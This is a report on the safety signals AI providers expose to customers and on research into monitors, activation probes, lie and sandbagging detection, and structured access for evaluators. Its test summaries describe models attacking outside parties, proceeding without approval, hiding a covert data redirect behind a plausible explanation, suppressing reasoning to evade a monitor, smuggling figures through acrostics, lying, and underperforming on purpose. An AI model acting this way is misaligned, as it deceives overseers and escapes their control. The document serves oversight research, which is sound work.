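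These instructions make sense because the systems detect different things. OpenAI's misalignment monitor checks whether the agent has misunderstood or exceeded its instructions. Anthropic's refusal field flags content that Anthropic's policies don't allow, often content the user asked for. The payroll company might see a refusal if an engineer asked the agent to demonstrate a security flaw in the company's own software. It would have no reason to expect one if the agent quietly "corrected" a client's records, because changing a payroll record doesn't in itself violate the policies.

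Anthropic's classifiers have the advantage that they can end a reply while the model is still writing it, whereas OpenAI's monitor may flag a command after the customer's software has run it. A monitor for misbehaving agents that worked during the reply could stop a harmful command before it ran, but it would have to decide without seeing the command's result.

Customers of Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent for them, get similar information in a slightly different form. A refused turn ends and the session becomes idle. The details are sometimes missing, so Anthropic tells developers to check two fields and treat the turn as refused if either shows a refusal.

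Activations may already play a part in these refusals. Anthropic's experimental system from January 2026 combined a probe's score with a text classifier's to decide whether to block a reply. If Anthropic uses that design for live refusals, the category its customers receive is already based partly on activations. Customers can't tell whether it does, because the documentation refers only to "streaming classifiers".

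### Google's safety ratings

In 2025, Google's Gemini API could rate a reply in four categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Each rating gave the probability of harm as negligible, low, medium or high. On Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, customers could also receive scores between 0 and 1 for probability and severity. The two scores can differ a lot. For example, a mild insult may score high for probability of harassment but low for severity.

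Customers could also choose how high a rating had to be before Google blocked a reply. This gives them more control than OpenAI's alerts or Anthropic's refusals do, and it lets a children's game and a legal research service use different limits.

However, the ratings are of little use to the payroll company because they concern the content of a reply, and a command that deletes a table of salaries contains no harassment or hate speech. Google DeepMind has put probes for cyberattacks into public versions of Gemini, but the four categories include no separate rating for cyberattacks. The most detailed scores that any provider returned therefore covered the kind of harm that customers can most easily check by reading the text.

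### Log-probabilities and reasoning

Providers have become less willing to show customers other intermediate results. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's API could return log-probabilities for up to 20 alternatives at each token, but not when a model was in reasoning mode. Google offered log-probabilities for some Gemini models, and Anthropic's API did not offer them. Customers often had to choose between a strong reasoning model and a measure of the model's uncertainty.

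In 2025, all three companies returned summaries of their reasoning models' chains of thought instead of the full text. Anthropic had shown the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but moved to summaries with Claude 4. Customers who needed the full text could ask its sales team. External evaluators such as METR sometimes get more than the summaries.

A summary is enough for an engineer who wants a rough idea of how the agent approached a problem. It is a weaker basis for a safety monitor, because the model that writes it might omit details such as a brief remark about getting around an approval step. OpenAI's misalignment monitor doesn't have this limitation if it reads the original reasoning, which is one reason customers can't easily replace it with their own monitor.

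Providers can send the customer an encrypted copy of a model's full reasoning, which the customer's software returns with the next request so the model can continue from it. The software may store this copy but cannot read it. The payroll company could have every copy in its logs and still be unable to find out why its agent changed a record.

### What customers of open-weight models can get

Companies that use open-weight models can buy activation monitoring. Since October 2026, Goodfire has sold its monitors through Baseten, which hosts open-weight models. Goodfire's published results for Kimi K3 suggest that such monitors can catch most malicious hacking sessions at a small fraction of a text monitor's cost.

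The customer doesn't need to run the model for this, because Baseten's machines compute the activations, just as OpenAI's do for Astra. Only OpenAI can attach a probe to Astra, so OpenAI decides whether to use one. But any company with the weights of Kimi K3 can train a probe and offer it to a host or a customer, so customers of open-weight models can choose among monitors from companies that did not develop the model.

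A monitor for hacking would still not address most of the payroll company's worries. To detect when its agent exceeds its task, the company would need a probe trained on examples of that behaviour, and would have to test it on the company's own traffic.

A company with the necessary engineers can run the model itself and use open-source tools, such as the library Undercurrent. It can then record activations, choose its own labels and thresholds, and see a score for every token. It can also hold back each command until the score is ready. Customers of closed models can't do this with the alerts and refusals that OpenAI and Anthropic offer. But the company has to pay for the hardware and retrain its probes when it changes models.

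Goodfire had earlier let customers use a model's internals without running the model themselves. Its Ember API, which opened in December 2024, hosted versions of Meta's Llama models. Developers could search for sparse autoencoder features, see which ones were active in a text, and strengthen or weaken them. Anthropic's experimental steering API let developers adjust features but not inspect them. Goodfire could run its service without Meta's involvement because Llama's weights were public.

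Ember also shows that it is technically possible for a host to give customers detailed internal signals through an ordinary API. For a closed model, only the provider could offer this, and it would have to consider what the signals might reveal about the model.

The table compares what customers can get from each supplier. The Google entries, and the log-probability and chain-of-thought entries for all three providers, describe the APIs as they were at the end of 2025.

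| Signal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a safety system stopped the model | Error code, for some requests | Stop reason "refusal" | Stop reason | Depends on the host, or on the customer's own software |
| Warning that an agent may have exceeded its instructions | Alert, for Astra models | Not in the refusal fields | Not in the safety ratings | If the customer builds or buys a monitor for it |
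| Category of concern | Four categories | Policy category, sometimes empty | Four categories | Depends on the monitor |
| Score | No | No | Yes, on Vertex AI | Yes, if the customer runs the monitor |
| Choice of threshold | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the customer runs the monitor |
| Log-probabilities | Not in reasoning mode | No | For some models | All, if the customer runs the model |
| Chain of thought | Summary | Summary, with full text by arrangement | Summary | Full, if the customer runs the model |
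| Activation monitor from another company | No | No | No | Yes, such as Goodfire's through Baseten |
| Raw activations | No | No | No | Yes, if the customer runs the model |

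## What can a customer do without the internals?

A customer of a closed model can control what the model's agent can access and review everything the agent writes and does, though the customer can't read the model's activations. Those two measures are enough for some of the payroll company's worries.

### Permissions and approval

The simplest way to keep the agent from exceeding its task is to give it a read-only copy of the database, so that it can't change a record whatever happens inside the model. A customer can also block outgoing connections except to a short list of addresses. This protects the salary table if a prompt injection causes the agent to try to send it elsewhere.

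Telling the agent to stay within limits is weaker than blocking its connection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. Astra went after outside parties in 60 of 499 attempts, for instance by trying to get malicious code into open-source software. Ruling out internet access more explicitly in the instructions reduced this to 2 of 500. A blocked connection would have been a barrier in those two attempts as well.

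Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), in some cases after recognising them as automated. The company's own software therefore has to enforce approval by holding a command until a named person releases it. If 400 sessions a day each produced 50 commands, people would have to approve 20,000 commands a day, and nobody would read them properly. The company could instead require approval only for changes to live data and for outgoing transfers.

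The person who approves a change still needs to know whether it is right. A command that updates 40 salary records looks much the same whether or not the new figures are correct. Permissions limit how much damage an agent can do, but they can't show whether it does its permitted work honestly.

### Monitoring the agent's actions

A text monitor can check the work that permissions allow. It reads the task, the agent's commands and their results, and estimates how suspicious each step is. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared such monitors with probes on large open-weight models. They gave each model an ordinary task in a simulated workplace and, in some runs, a second task the user had not asked for. The text monitors saw neither the agent's reasoning nor the instructions for the second task.

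The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad step a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. On two sets of scenarios, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, and the best text monitors had 0.977 and 0.976.

That is nearly a tie, but AUROC covers every threshold, including ones with too many false alarms to use. When both were set to flag 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught more of the steps after the agent had begun its hidden task than Kimi K3 did as a text monitor, by 25 to 28 percentage points. Even 1% may be too high, because an agent that takes 50 harmless steps per session would set off an average of one false alarm every two sessions.

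The study also tested three closed models as text monitors, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They did worse than the best open-weight monitors because their providers blocked some of the requests. The payroll company could avoid these blocks by keeping its closed model as the agent and using an open-weight model to check the agent's actions.

Checking actions also helps against prompt injection. A monitor may not detect a malicious comment in a source file, but it can flag a command to upload salaries because that has nothing to do with the March export. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of injection attacks hidden in outside material, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. About two attacks in a thousand still worked, so the company can't rely on the model alone.

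A plausible explanation can still fool a text monitor. In one OpenAI test, researchers told Astra to secretly send a model's requests to an unmonitored server. Astra described the change as a narrow, permitted test and continued doing genuine work alongside it. A monitor with access to both Astra's reasoning and its actions did not flag this.

### Signs that the agent is guessing

If the agent invents a tax rule, its actions may all be within its permissions. The company can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy turns this into a number by grouping the answers by meaning:

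SE = −Σ p(k) ln p(k)

Here p(k) is the share of answers in group k. The semantic entropy is about 1.03 if ten answers split into groups of five, three and two, and 0 if all ten agree.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested this at the bank BNY on seven datasets, including financial summaries and handwritten cheques. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, so on several datasets it was no better than guessing. The model often repeated its mistakes. For 39% to 99% of the questions it got wrong, depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers fell into one group. The grouping can also miss small but important differences, because changing one digit on a cheque, or in a salary at a payroll company, hardly changes the meaning of the answer.

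A score based on log-probabilities did better on GPT-5.4, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.81. The score normally uses the probabilities of several possible tokens at each step, but the API returned only one, so it measured how much the model's average confidence varied between answers. In a separate comparison on finance and law questions, using three tokens instead of one raised the score's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.72. Log-probabilities also miss confident mistakes. Of the wrong answers the model gave consistently, 21% to 56% looked more certain than a typical correct answer.

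Combining the two signals in a small classifier gave the best result in 11 of 26 comparisons and came within 0.05 of the best in 20. But the company would need labelled examples of its own agent's mistakes to train the classifier, and ten answers to every question it wanted to check.

Access to activations would help with some of these mistakes. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 hallucination detectors on the same answers from four small open-weight models, across 17 datasets. On average, access made little difference. For Qwen3-8B, black-box detectors averaged 0.61, while those that used log-probabilities and those that used activations both averaged 0.65. For Llama 3.2-3B, all three groups averaged about 0.66, with the detectors that used activations slightly behind.

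The differences between the best detectors are larger, especially for an agent's tool calls:

| Best detector for tool calls (AUROC) | Llama 3.1-8B | Llama 3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Log-probabilities | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Activations | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Part of this lead probably comes from training, because on three of the four models the best white-box detector had learned from labelled examples of the same task, and the text-only methods had not. The lead also disappears on other tasks. For summaries by Llama 3.2-3B, a method that compared repeated answers scored 0.70, and the best white-box detector scored 0.62. A model's own stated confidence was usually a poor guide. On Llama 3.2-3B, it averaged 0.58, while methods that compared repeated answers averaged 0.68 to 0.69.

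### Catching a lie

An agent that lies may know the right answer, so signs of uncertainty may not reveal the lie, and sometimes the text can't either. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. For users on the free tier, the model behaved normally and gave the same denial truthfully. A probe separated true from false denials almost perfectly for enterprise users (AUROC 0.997) and flagged only 2% of the free-tier denials. No monitor could do this from the words of the denial alone. A customer could still discover the behaviour by asking for a recommendation many times under both tiers and comparing how often Bird Labs came up.

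A method that takes less compute is to ask the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the log-probabilities of an admission and a denial. The model may answer "Yes" whether or not it lied, but with less certainty after a lie. Across eight models with hidden goals, this method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the study's most flexible probe. A customer could use this method if the API returned log-probabilities for both answers.

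Other tests of log-probabilities went much worse. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared four lie detectors at AISI. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Chance is 0.5. When a prompt told models to lie, two probes scored 0.85 and 0.81, and a classifier that used log-probabilities from unrelated follow-up questions scored 0.85. On models that had learned to lie in training, the probes fell to 0.52 and 0.65, and the classifier fell to 0.50. A language model that read the full chain of thought scored 0.82.

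The method that needs no activations clearly won, but the test favoured it. To be sure that their models were lying, Cooney and colleagues kept only cases where the reasoning showed that the model knew the truth. This excluded lies that left no trace in the reasoning.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results from probes on seven of those models and one of their own. They trained the probes on up to 153,000 transcripts and let them use several layers at once. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, but only 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at maths. The researchers withheld the reasoning from the probes, but they too had selected lies that a chain-of-thought monitor could catch. So neither study measures how well probes detect lies that the reasoning conceals, which are the lies a customer would most need them to detect.

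An agent could also mislead the company by doing a task badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which hid their abilities in tests unless the prompt contained a password. Another team had 160 person-hours to find them, using transcripts, prompts and probes. It found one sandbagger, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three harmless models.

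The first team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. The probes detected deception in one of them, but they also raised false alarms on harmless models with odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. Fine-tuning worked best. A single correct example from the test restored the full abilities of every sandbagger. But fine-tuning also improved some harmless models, and the second team's final score was only two out of five. With so few models and one team of investigators, the game can't give reliable detection rates. A customer of a closed model could try fine-tuning only if the provider offered it.

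### Why reasoning text is becoming weaker evidence

The chain-of-thought reader did best in AISI's comparison, but it needs the full reasoning, which most customers don't get. The reasoning is also becoming less informative. OpenAI reports lower chain-of-thought monitorability for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a monitor can infer less about Astra's behaviour from its reasoning.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
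|---|---|---|
| Reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens that follows an instruction about its own style or content | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same ability in AISI's tests | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem the model can solve half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberately wrong answers that a reasoning monitor catches when the model has instructions to evade it | Nearly 100% | Less than 11% |

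The first two rows measure how well a model can control its reasoning text. GPT-5.5 succeeded only 1.7% of the time. In one example, OpenAI asked models a history question and told them to think about anything else. Astra filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

The third row covers problems the model can solve without writing any reasoning. The times are roughly how long those problems would take a skilled person. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of them in training, which would inflate its figure. If a model can work something out without writing it down, a monitor has less to read, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. Astra's shorter reasoning explains most of the decline in OpenAI's ordinary tests. When Astra wrote as much as Sol did, most of the gap closed, but a gap remained in a test of destructive actions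 and one of the health tests.

Astra also wrote much less reasoning when it knew about a monitor. OpenAI told it to attack a decoy server and, in some runs, mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning but not its actions. In those runs, some of Astra's successful attacks contained no reasoning. When the monitor could also see the actions, it caught every attack.

Monitoring a model's actions is less useful when the misbehaviour is deliberately doing a job badly. In the test behind the table's last row, OpenAI told Astra to get questions wrong on purpose, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The first stage of OpenAI's production monitor, which has access to both reasoning and actions, caught almost none of this from either model. The payroll company would have the same trouble telling a deliberately wrong tax calculation from an honest mistake.

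Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to misbehave or evade a monitor, so they show what Astra can do, not how often it does it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text. Its actions were also easier to monitor than Sol's, sometimes because it was worse at hiding what it was doing. When the models had to smuggle out confidential figures, Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

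Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, was "deeply worried by the trend of decreasing CoT monitorability", Transformer reported. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought (CoT), and it is investigating activation monitoring. Its customers can't monitor activations and depend on summaries of the reasoning, which may be missing. AISI found that up to 80% of Astra's summaries never arrived on long simulated hacking tasks.

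### Studying an open model in place of a closed one

The company might instead study an open-weight model and hope that what it learns also applies to the closed one. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at Meta in *Surrogate Fidelity*, using eleven models from four families: four Llama models, four Qwen 2.5 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They left out Claude and the GPT-5 family, which they say offer no log-probabilities, although Pawar and colleagues got some from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4.

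In the main test, each model read a passage and answered a yes-or-no question. The researchers calculated its log-odds:

ℓ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

They then removed one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded how much ℓ changed. This change, Δℓ, is the sentence's attribution, which measures how much the answer depends on that sentence.

Suppose two models read an employment contract and both give a 90% probability that the employee is owed overtime, so ℓ is 2.20 for each. Removing the sentence about working hours lowers the first model's probability to 60% and the second's to 88%, so the sentence's attribution is 1.79 for the first model and 0.20 for the second. The models agree on the answer, but only the first relies much on that sentence.

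For open-weight models, the researchers could also look at the activations behind these numbers. The log-odds equal z·v, where z is the final activation vector, after the model has rescaled it, and v is the direction that separates "yes" from "no". Removing a sentence changes z by Δz, so

Δℓ = Δz·v = ‖Δz‖ ‖v‖ cos(Δz, v)

The attribution therefore depends on how far the activations move and whether they move along v. The researchers compared both across models, along with attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The table gives the median r² over pairs of models, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

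| What the researchers compared | Removing sentences | Removing words |
|---|---|---|
| Answers (log-odds) | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Attributions | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| How far activations move | 0.843 | 0.538 |
| Whether they move along v | 0.201 | 0.019 |
| Average attention | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| One model's average attention against another's attributions | 0.002 | 0.002 |

So two models can attend to the same words and give the same answers while depending on different parts of the text. Attention patterns were the most similar, yet they predicted almost nothing about which sentences mattered to another model. The 0.451 for sentences is well above the 0.175 from shuffled attributions but well below the 0.913 or more from repeated measurements.

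An earlier abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* concluded that agreement in predictions "substantially overstates" agreement in behaviour. Answers agreed more than attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons across all the benchmarks. The later version qualifies this, because much of the agreement in answers comes from both models saying yes to some questions and no to others. When the correct answer was yes, median agreement was 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for attributions. When it was no, the medians were 0.407 and 0.429. When both models were right, attributions agreed more than log-odds did. So matching answers don't show that two models have similar confidence or similar reasons.

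A surrogate can still be useful in easy cases. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence most influenced GPT-4o's answer. In the third of prompts where one sentence strongly supported the answer, Qwen picked the right one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a method that only counted shared words and 29% for chance. On the other prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Its confidence in a guess did not indicate whether the guess was reliable.

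The payroll company could use an open model to find suspicious sentences in a prompt, then remove them from the closed model's prompt and see whether its behaviour changes. The second step provides the evidence about the closed model. Without log-probabilities, the company could repeat each request and count the answers. It should be much more cautious about assuming that a harmful direction found in an open model also exists in the closed one, since open models agreed poorly even on whether the answer moved toward "yes" or "no". The study did not test probes, steering or agents, and according to the study, open-ended writing would need new measures.

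### Switching to an open-weight model

The company can get evidence from its own agent's activations only by running that agent on an open-weight model, which would also give it the full reasoning and every log-probability. It could start from the training data and probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues have released. But their probes did far worse on the smallest model in each family than on larger ones, so the company would probably need a large model and the hardware to run it.

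Open-weight models can also cause problems, as some models from China repeat false official positions on politically sensitive questions. A text monitor built on a similar model may make the same error and miss these false answers, but the probes in *Telling FIBS* identified them with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model tested. Such answers matter little for payroll but could matter for a news or research service.

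The company would lose OpenAI's misalignment monitor and have to decide for itself who responds to an alert at night. It would also have to test how well the new model resists prompt injection, because the 99.79% figure applies only to Astra. The new agent might well be less capable, since the leading providers keep their strongest models closed.

Better detection may not make up for a weaker agent. Suppose the closed model gets 2% of its changes wrong and the company's checks catch half of these errors, so that 1% of all changes are wrong and go unnoticed. If an open-weight model gets 5% of its changes wrong and a probe helps the company catch three quarters of these errors, 1.25% of all changes are wrong and go unnoticed. The company could measure these rates by having both agents redo the same past repairs, whose correct results it already knows. It could also use the open-weight agent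 only for jobs that touch live salary records and the closed one for the rest.

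## What do structured-access proposals say, and whom do they serve?

A company that stays with a closed model can learn from its agent's activations only if the provider cooperates. Since 2022, researchers have proposed several ways for a provider to give others access to a model's internals while keeping the weights on its own machines, which is usually called structured access. Nearly all of the proposals would give this access to researchers and evaluators, and paying customers like the payroll company appear mostly as beneficiaries of their findings.

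### Lending the tool and keeping the information

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) is mainly concerned with misuse. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't take them back or control what people do with them, and publishing only some parts of the system doesn't help much. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive replies, so they published the model without the code that produces text from it. Users couldn't generate any text without that code, but those who found substitute code online could generate text without restriction.

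Shevlane proposes that the developer let people use the model as a tool but withhold the information they would need to rebuild it. The developer controls who uses the model and for what, and prevents users from getting around those controls by modifying or copying it. OpenAI's API for GPT-3 was an early example. OpenAI approved users, allowed some uses, banned others such as spam, and decided the rest case by case.

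Customers were therefore part of structured access from the start, but mainly as people whose use needed limits. Shevlane suggests that users could fine-tune a model under the developer's control. The two suggestions about internals are for outside researchers. A researcher could upload a tool that automates an analysis, and the developer would run it on the model and send back the results. Alternatively, approved researchers could get deeper access through an interface if they agreed not to share anything that would help someone recreate the model. Shevlane leaves open whether they could study single neurons or only the activations of whole layers.

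The upload arrangement could in principle work for the payroll company, which could send the provider a probe that detects when an agent exceeds its task and receive a score. But training the probe requires activations, which the company doesn't have, so the provider would have to train it using the company's labelled examples. The company would also want the probe to run on every session, whereas a researcher might need only one set of results.

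One criticism of structured access is that it gives a lot of power to developers, who have a commercial interest in the outcome. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, including a minimum level of access for researchers. Publishing the weights would give each user the freedom to use a model, but no say in how others use it. This reply is good for the public as a whole, but it does less for a customer who wants a safety signal, because the rules Shevlane has in mind would guarantee access to researchers, not customers.

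### How much access is enough?

Bucknall and Trager wanted to find the least access that would let outsiders do useful safety research. They sorted access into five groups: sampling from the model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and having background information such as the training data. They then checked which kinds of access published papers had used, and interviewed 12 AI researchers.

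The access researchers needed depended on what they studied. People who tested a model's behaviour could do much of their work with prompts and replies, preferably with fine-tuning as well. Studying its internal mechanisms required reading and changing almost everything in the model. Seven interviewees, all based mainly at universities, said that access affected which projects they pursued. Eight complained that they lacked information about models. In one published case, a researcher attributed a model's behaviour to a type of training that the developer had not used.

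Bucknall and Trager recommend a "research API" for sufficiently trusted researchers on relevant projects. Its core features would be logits, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, more information about each model, families of related models, and continued access to old versions after new ones come out. They do not include access to activations.

The interviews suggest two reasons for leaving them out. First, methods for studying internals were immature in 2023, and one interviewee said none was practical for the largest models. Probes have since become practical, and OpenAI now runs them on every token its own agents sample. Second, the interviewees disagreed about whether outsiders could study internals without learning a developer's secrets. One thought some methods could show where a model handles information without revealing the actual numbers. Another expected any such method to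 reveal the number and size of the model's components.

Two of the recommended features, knowing exactly which model version is in use and being able to keep it, would help the payroll company as much as any researcher because its tests of the agent would stay valid for longer. Neither feature requires the provider to reveal anything about the model's internals.

Casper and colleagues ask for much more, because they want auditors to be able to support strong claims about safety. They would give auditors white-box access, as well as documents, code, data and the results of internal tests. They suggest protecting the developer's secrets with technical, physical and legal safeguards. For example, auditors could work on the developer's premises, or through an API that keeps the parameters on the developer's servers.

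The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Bucknall and Trager ask what useful research needs, while Casper and colleagues ask what it takes to rule out a failure.

### NNsight and NDIF

Researchers can already experiment remotely on the internals of open-weight models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service at Northeastern University in the United States, runs large open models on its own hardware. Users write their experiments with NNsight, an open-source Python library.

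Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a direction v, linked to caution, affects how a model answers a question. The experiment has four steps:

1. The researcher writes a short program that names the model, the prompt and a layer. It gives the change to make there, such as h′ = h + αv, and marks the results to save.
2. NNsight sends these instructions to NDIF instead of running the model on the researcher's computer.
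3. The server runs the model as far as the chosen layer, changes the activations, and lets the remaining layers continue from the changed version.
4. The server returns the saved results, such as the log-probability of each possible answer.

The researcher needs only an ordinary computer. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models NDIF has hosted, takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which makes it too large for most university groups to run. Doing the calculation on the server also greatly reduces data transfer. A prompt of a thousand tokens produces about 16 million numbers at a single layer of this model, but a researcher who runs a probe on the server needs to receive only a thousand scores.

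NDIF shows that outside users can read and change a model's activations on someone else's machines without holding the weights. It doesn't show that a provider can offer this access without revealing the model's secrets, because the weights of NDIF's models are already public and the server's results don't need protecting. A provider of a closed model would have to restrict which results users could save and which changes they could make.

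The payroll company could use a service like NDIF to find out whether a probe for its problem works on some open model, but not to monitor its agent, which runs on a closed model.

### Protecting both sides

Tlaie and Farrell (2025) consider how evaluators could study a closed model's internals remotely and securely. They call for evaluations that go deeper than black-box access allows, and describe the threats to both sides and safeguards such as secure hardware and confidentiality agreements.

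In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that evaluators have secrets too, since they may need to keep their test questions from the developer. In Shevlane's upload arrangement, the developer receives the researcher's tool and could train the next model to do well on it. The payroll company would have a similar problem, because its best test cases would come from past sessions and might contain salary records.

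One way to protect both sides is a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator can't read. The processor can also produce a signed record of the software it has loaded, a process called attestation, so each side can check the software before sending in anything secret. In June 2026, Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells such systems, described a design it had worked on with Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. The auditor supplies the test data and code, and the developer supplies the weights. The test runs inside the enclave, and the auditor receives only the results both sides agreed on beforehand.

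This is close to Shevlane's idea, except that the developer doesn't have to see the tool and the auditor doesn't have to trust the developer to run it honestly. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools need to handle large computations more efficiently before companies can rely on them at scale, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. That requirement is easier to meet for a week of testing than for an agent that works at all hours.

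### Access levels and equal treatment

Charnock and colleagues published their own proposal in January 2026. It concerns tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and considers three things separately: access to the model, information about it, and time. The authors combine the first two into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | When it might be suitable |
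|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and replies before release, possibly with the full chain of thought | System prompt, list of safety measures | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: log-probabilities, some activations, responses of safety filters, fine-tuning | Thresholds and accuracy of safety filters | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box: all activations and gradients, direct access to safety filters, fine-tuning with a custom objective | Full reports and transcripts of internal tests | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

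They believe the levels match three standards of access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually do little beyond running existing tests, because they don't have time to design new ones or repeat those that failed. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had a week. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may change the model so much that the evaluators end up testing a version it never releases.

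The threshold and accuracy of OpenAI's misalignment monitor, an item at AL2, would be very useful to the payroll company. With these figures, it could estimate how many alerts are false and how many problems the monitor misses. Charnock and colleagues would share such figures with evaluators, but they warn that details of safety measures could help attackers, and a provider can't be sure that none of its customers is an attacker.

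In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, asked for more specific access. They were concerned about evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes that it is being tested and can behave better than it does in use. They want evaluators to receive activations by default whenever there is reason to suspect evaluation awareness or deliberate underperformance, even if the model rarely mentions being tested. They also say evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present, so in practice the condition would always apply. They argue that training can suppress warning signs more easily in a model's text than in its activations.

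Their second request is for steerable endpoints. An endpoint is the address where software sends requests to a model, and a steerable one would let an evaluator turn down the model's apparent awareness of being tested. The evaluator would not need to build the steering vector. The request applies to companies that already have a method for doing this, such as Anthropic.

The third request is parity. If a company's own evaluators used some kind of access, outside evaluators should get something equivalent, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it or that an alternative works as well. Nobody has to keep a list of techniques up to date under this rule, because outsiders gain a claim to a new tool when the company starts using it. But parity gives outsiders nothing if the company never looks inside its own model, so it could slightly discourage companies from looking.

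### Outsiders inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the discussion shifted from giving evaluators remote access to having them work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught that incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, and many depend as much on the company's monitors and procedures as on the model. Evaluators who see only the final version shortly before release can't examine the internal use or the monitors and procedures.

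On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed these commitments but warned that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the companies ignore their findings.

OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

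| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Can sample versions from the run and read its transcripts and monitoring records |
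| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a handful of models and their full chains of thought |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Analyses model internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Only the description of Goodfire's work mentions model internals. The others may be able to study activations too, because Apollo gets the tools and compute it needs for independent testing, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff can use some of their own tools. But the published terms focus on transcripts, data and reasoning text, so embedded assessors aren't guaranteed the access to activations that Apollo and AVERI had requested in May.

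OpenAI keeps a good deal of control over the work. It approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. It can ask for redactions of confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

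Apollo has similar rights. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

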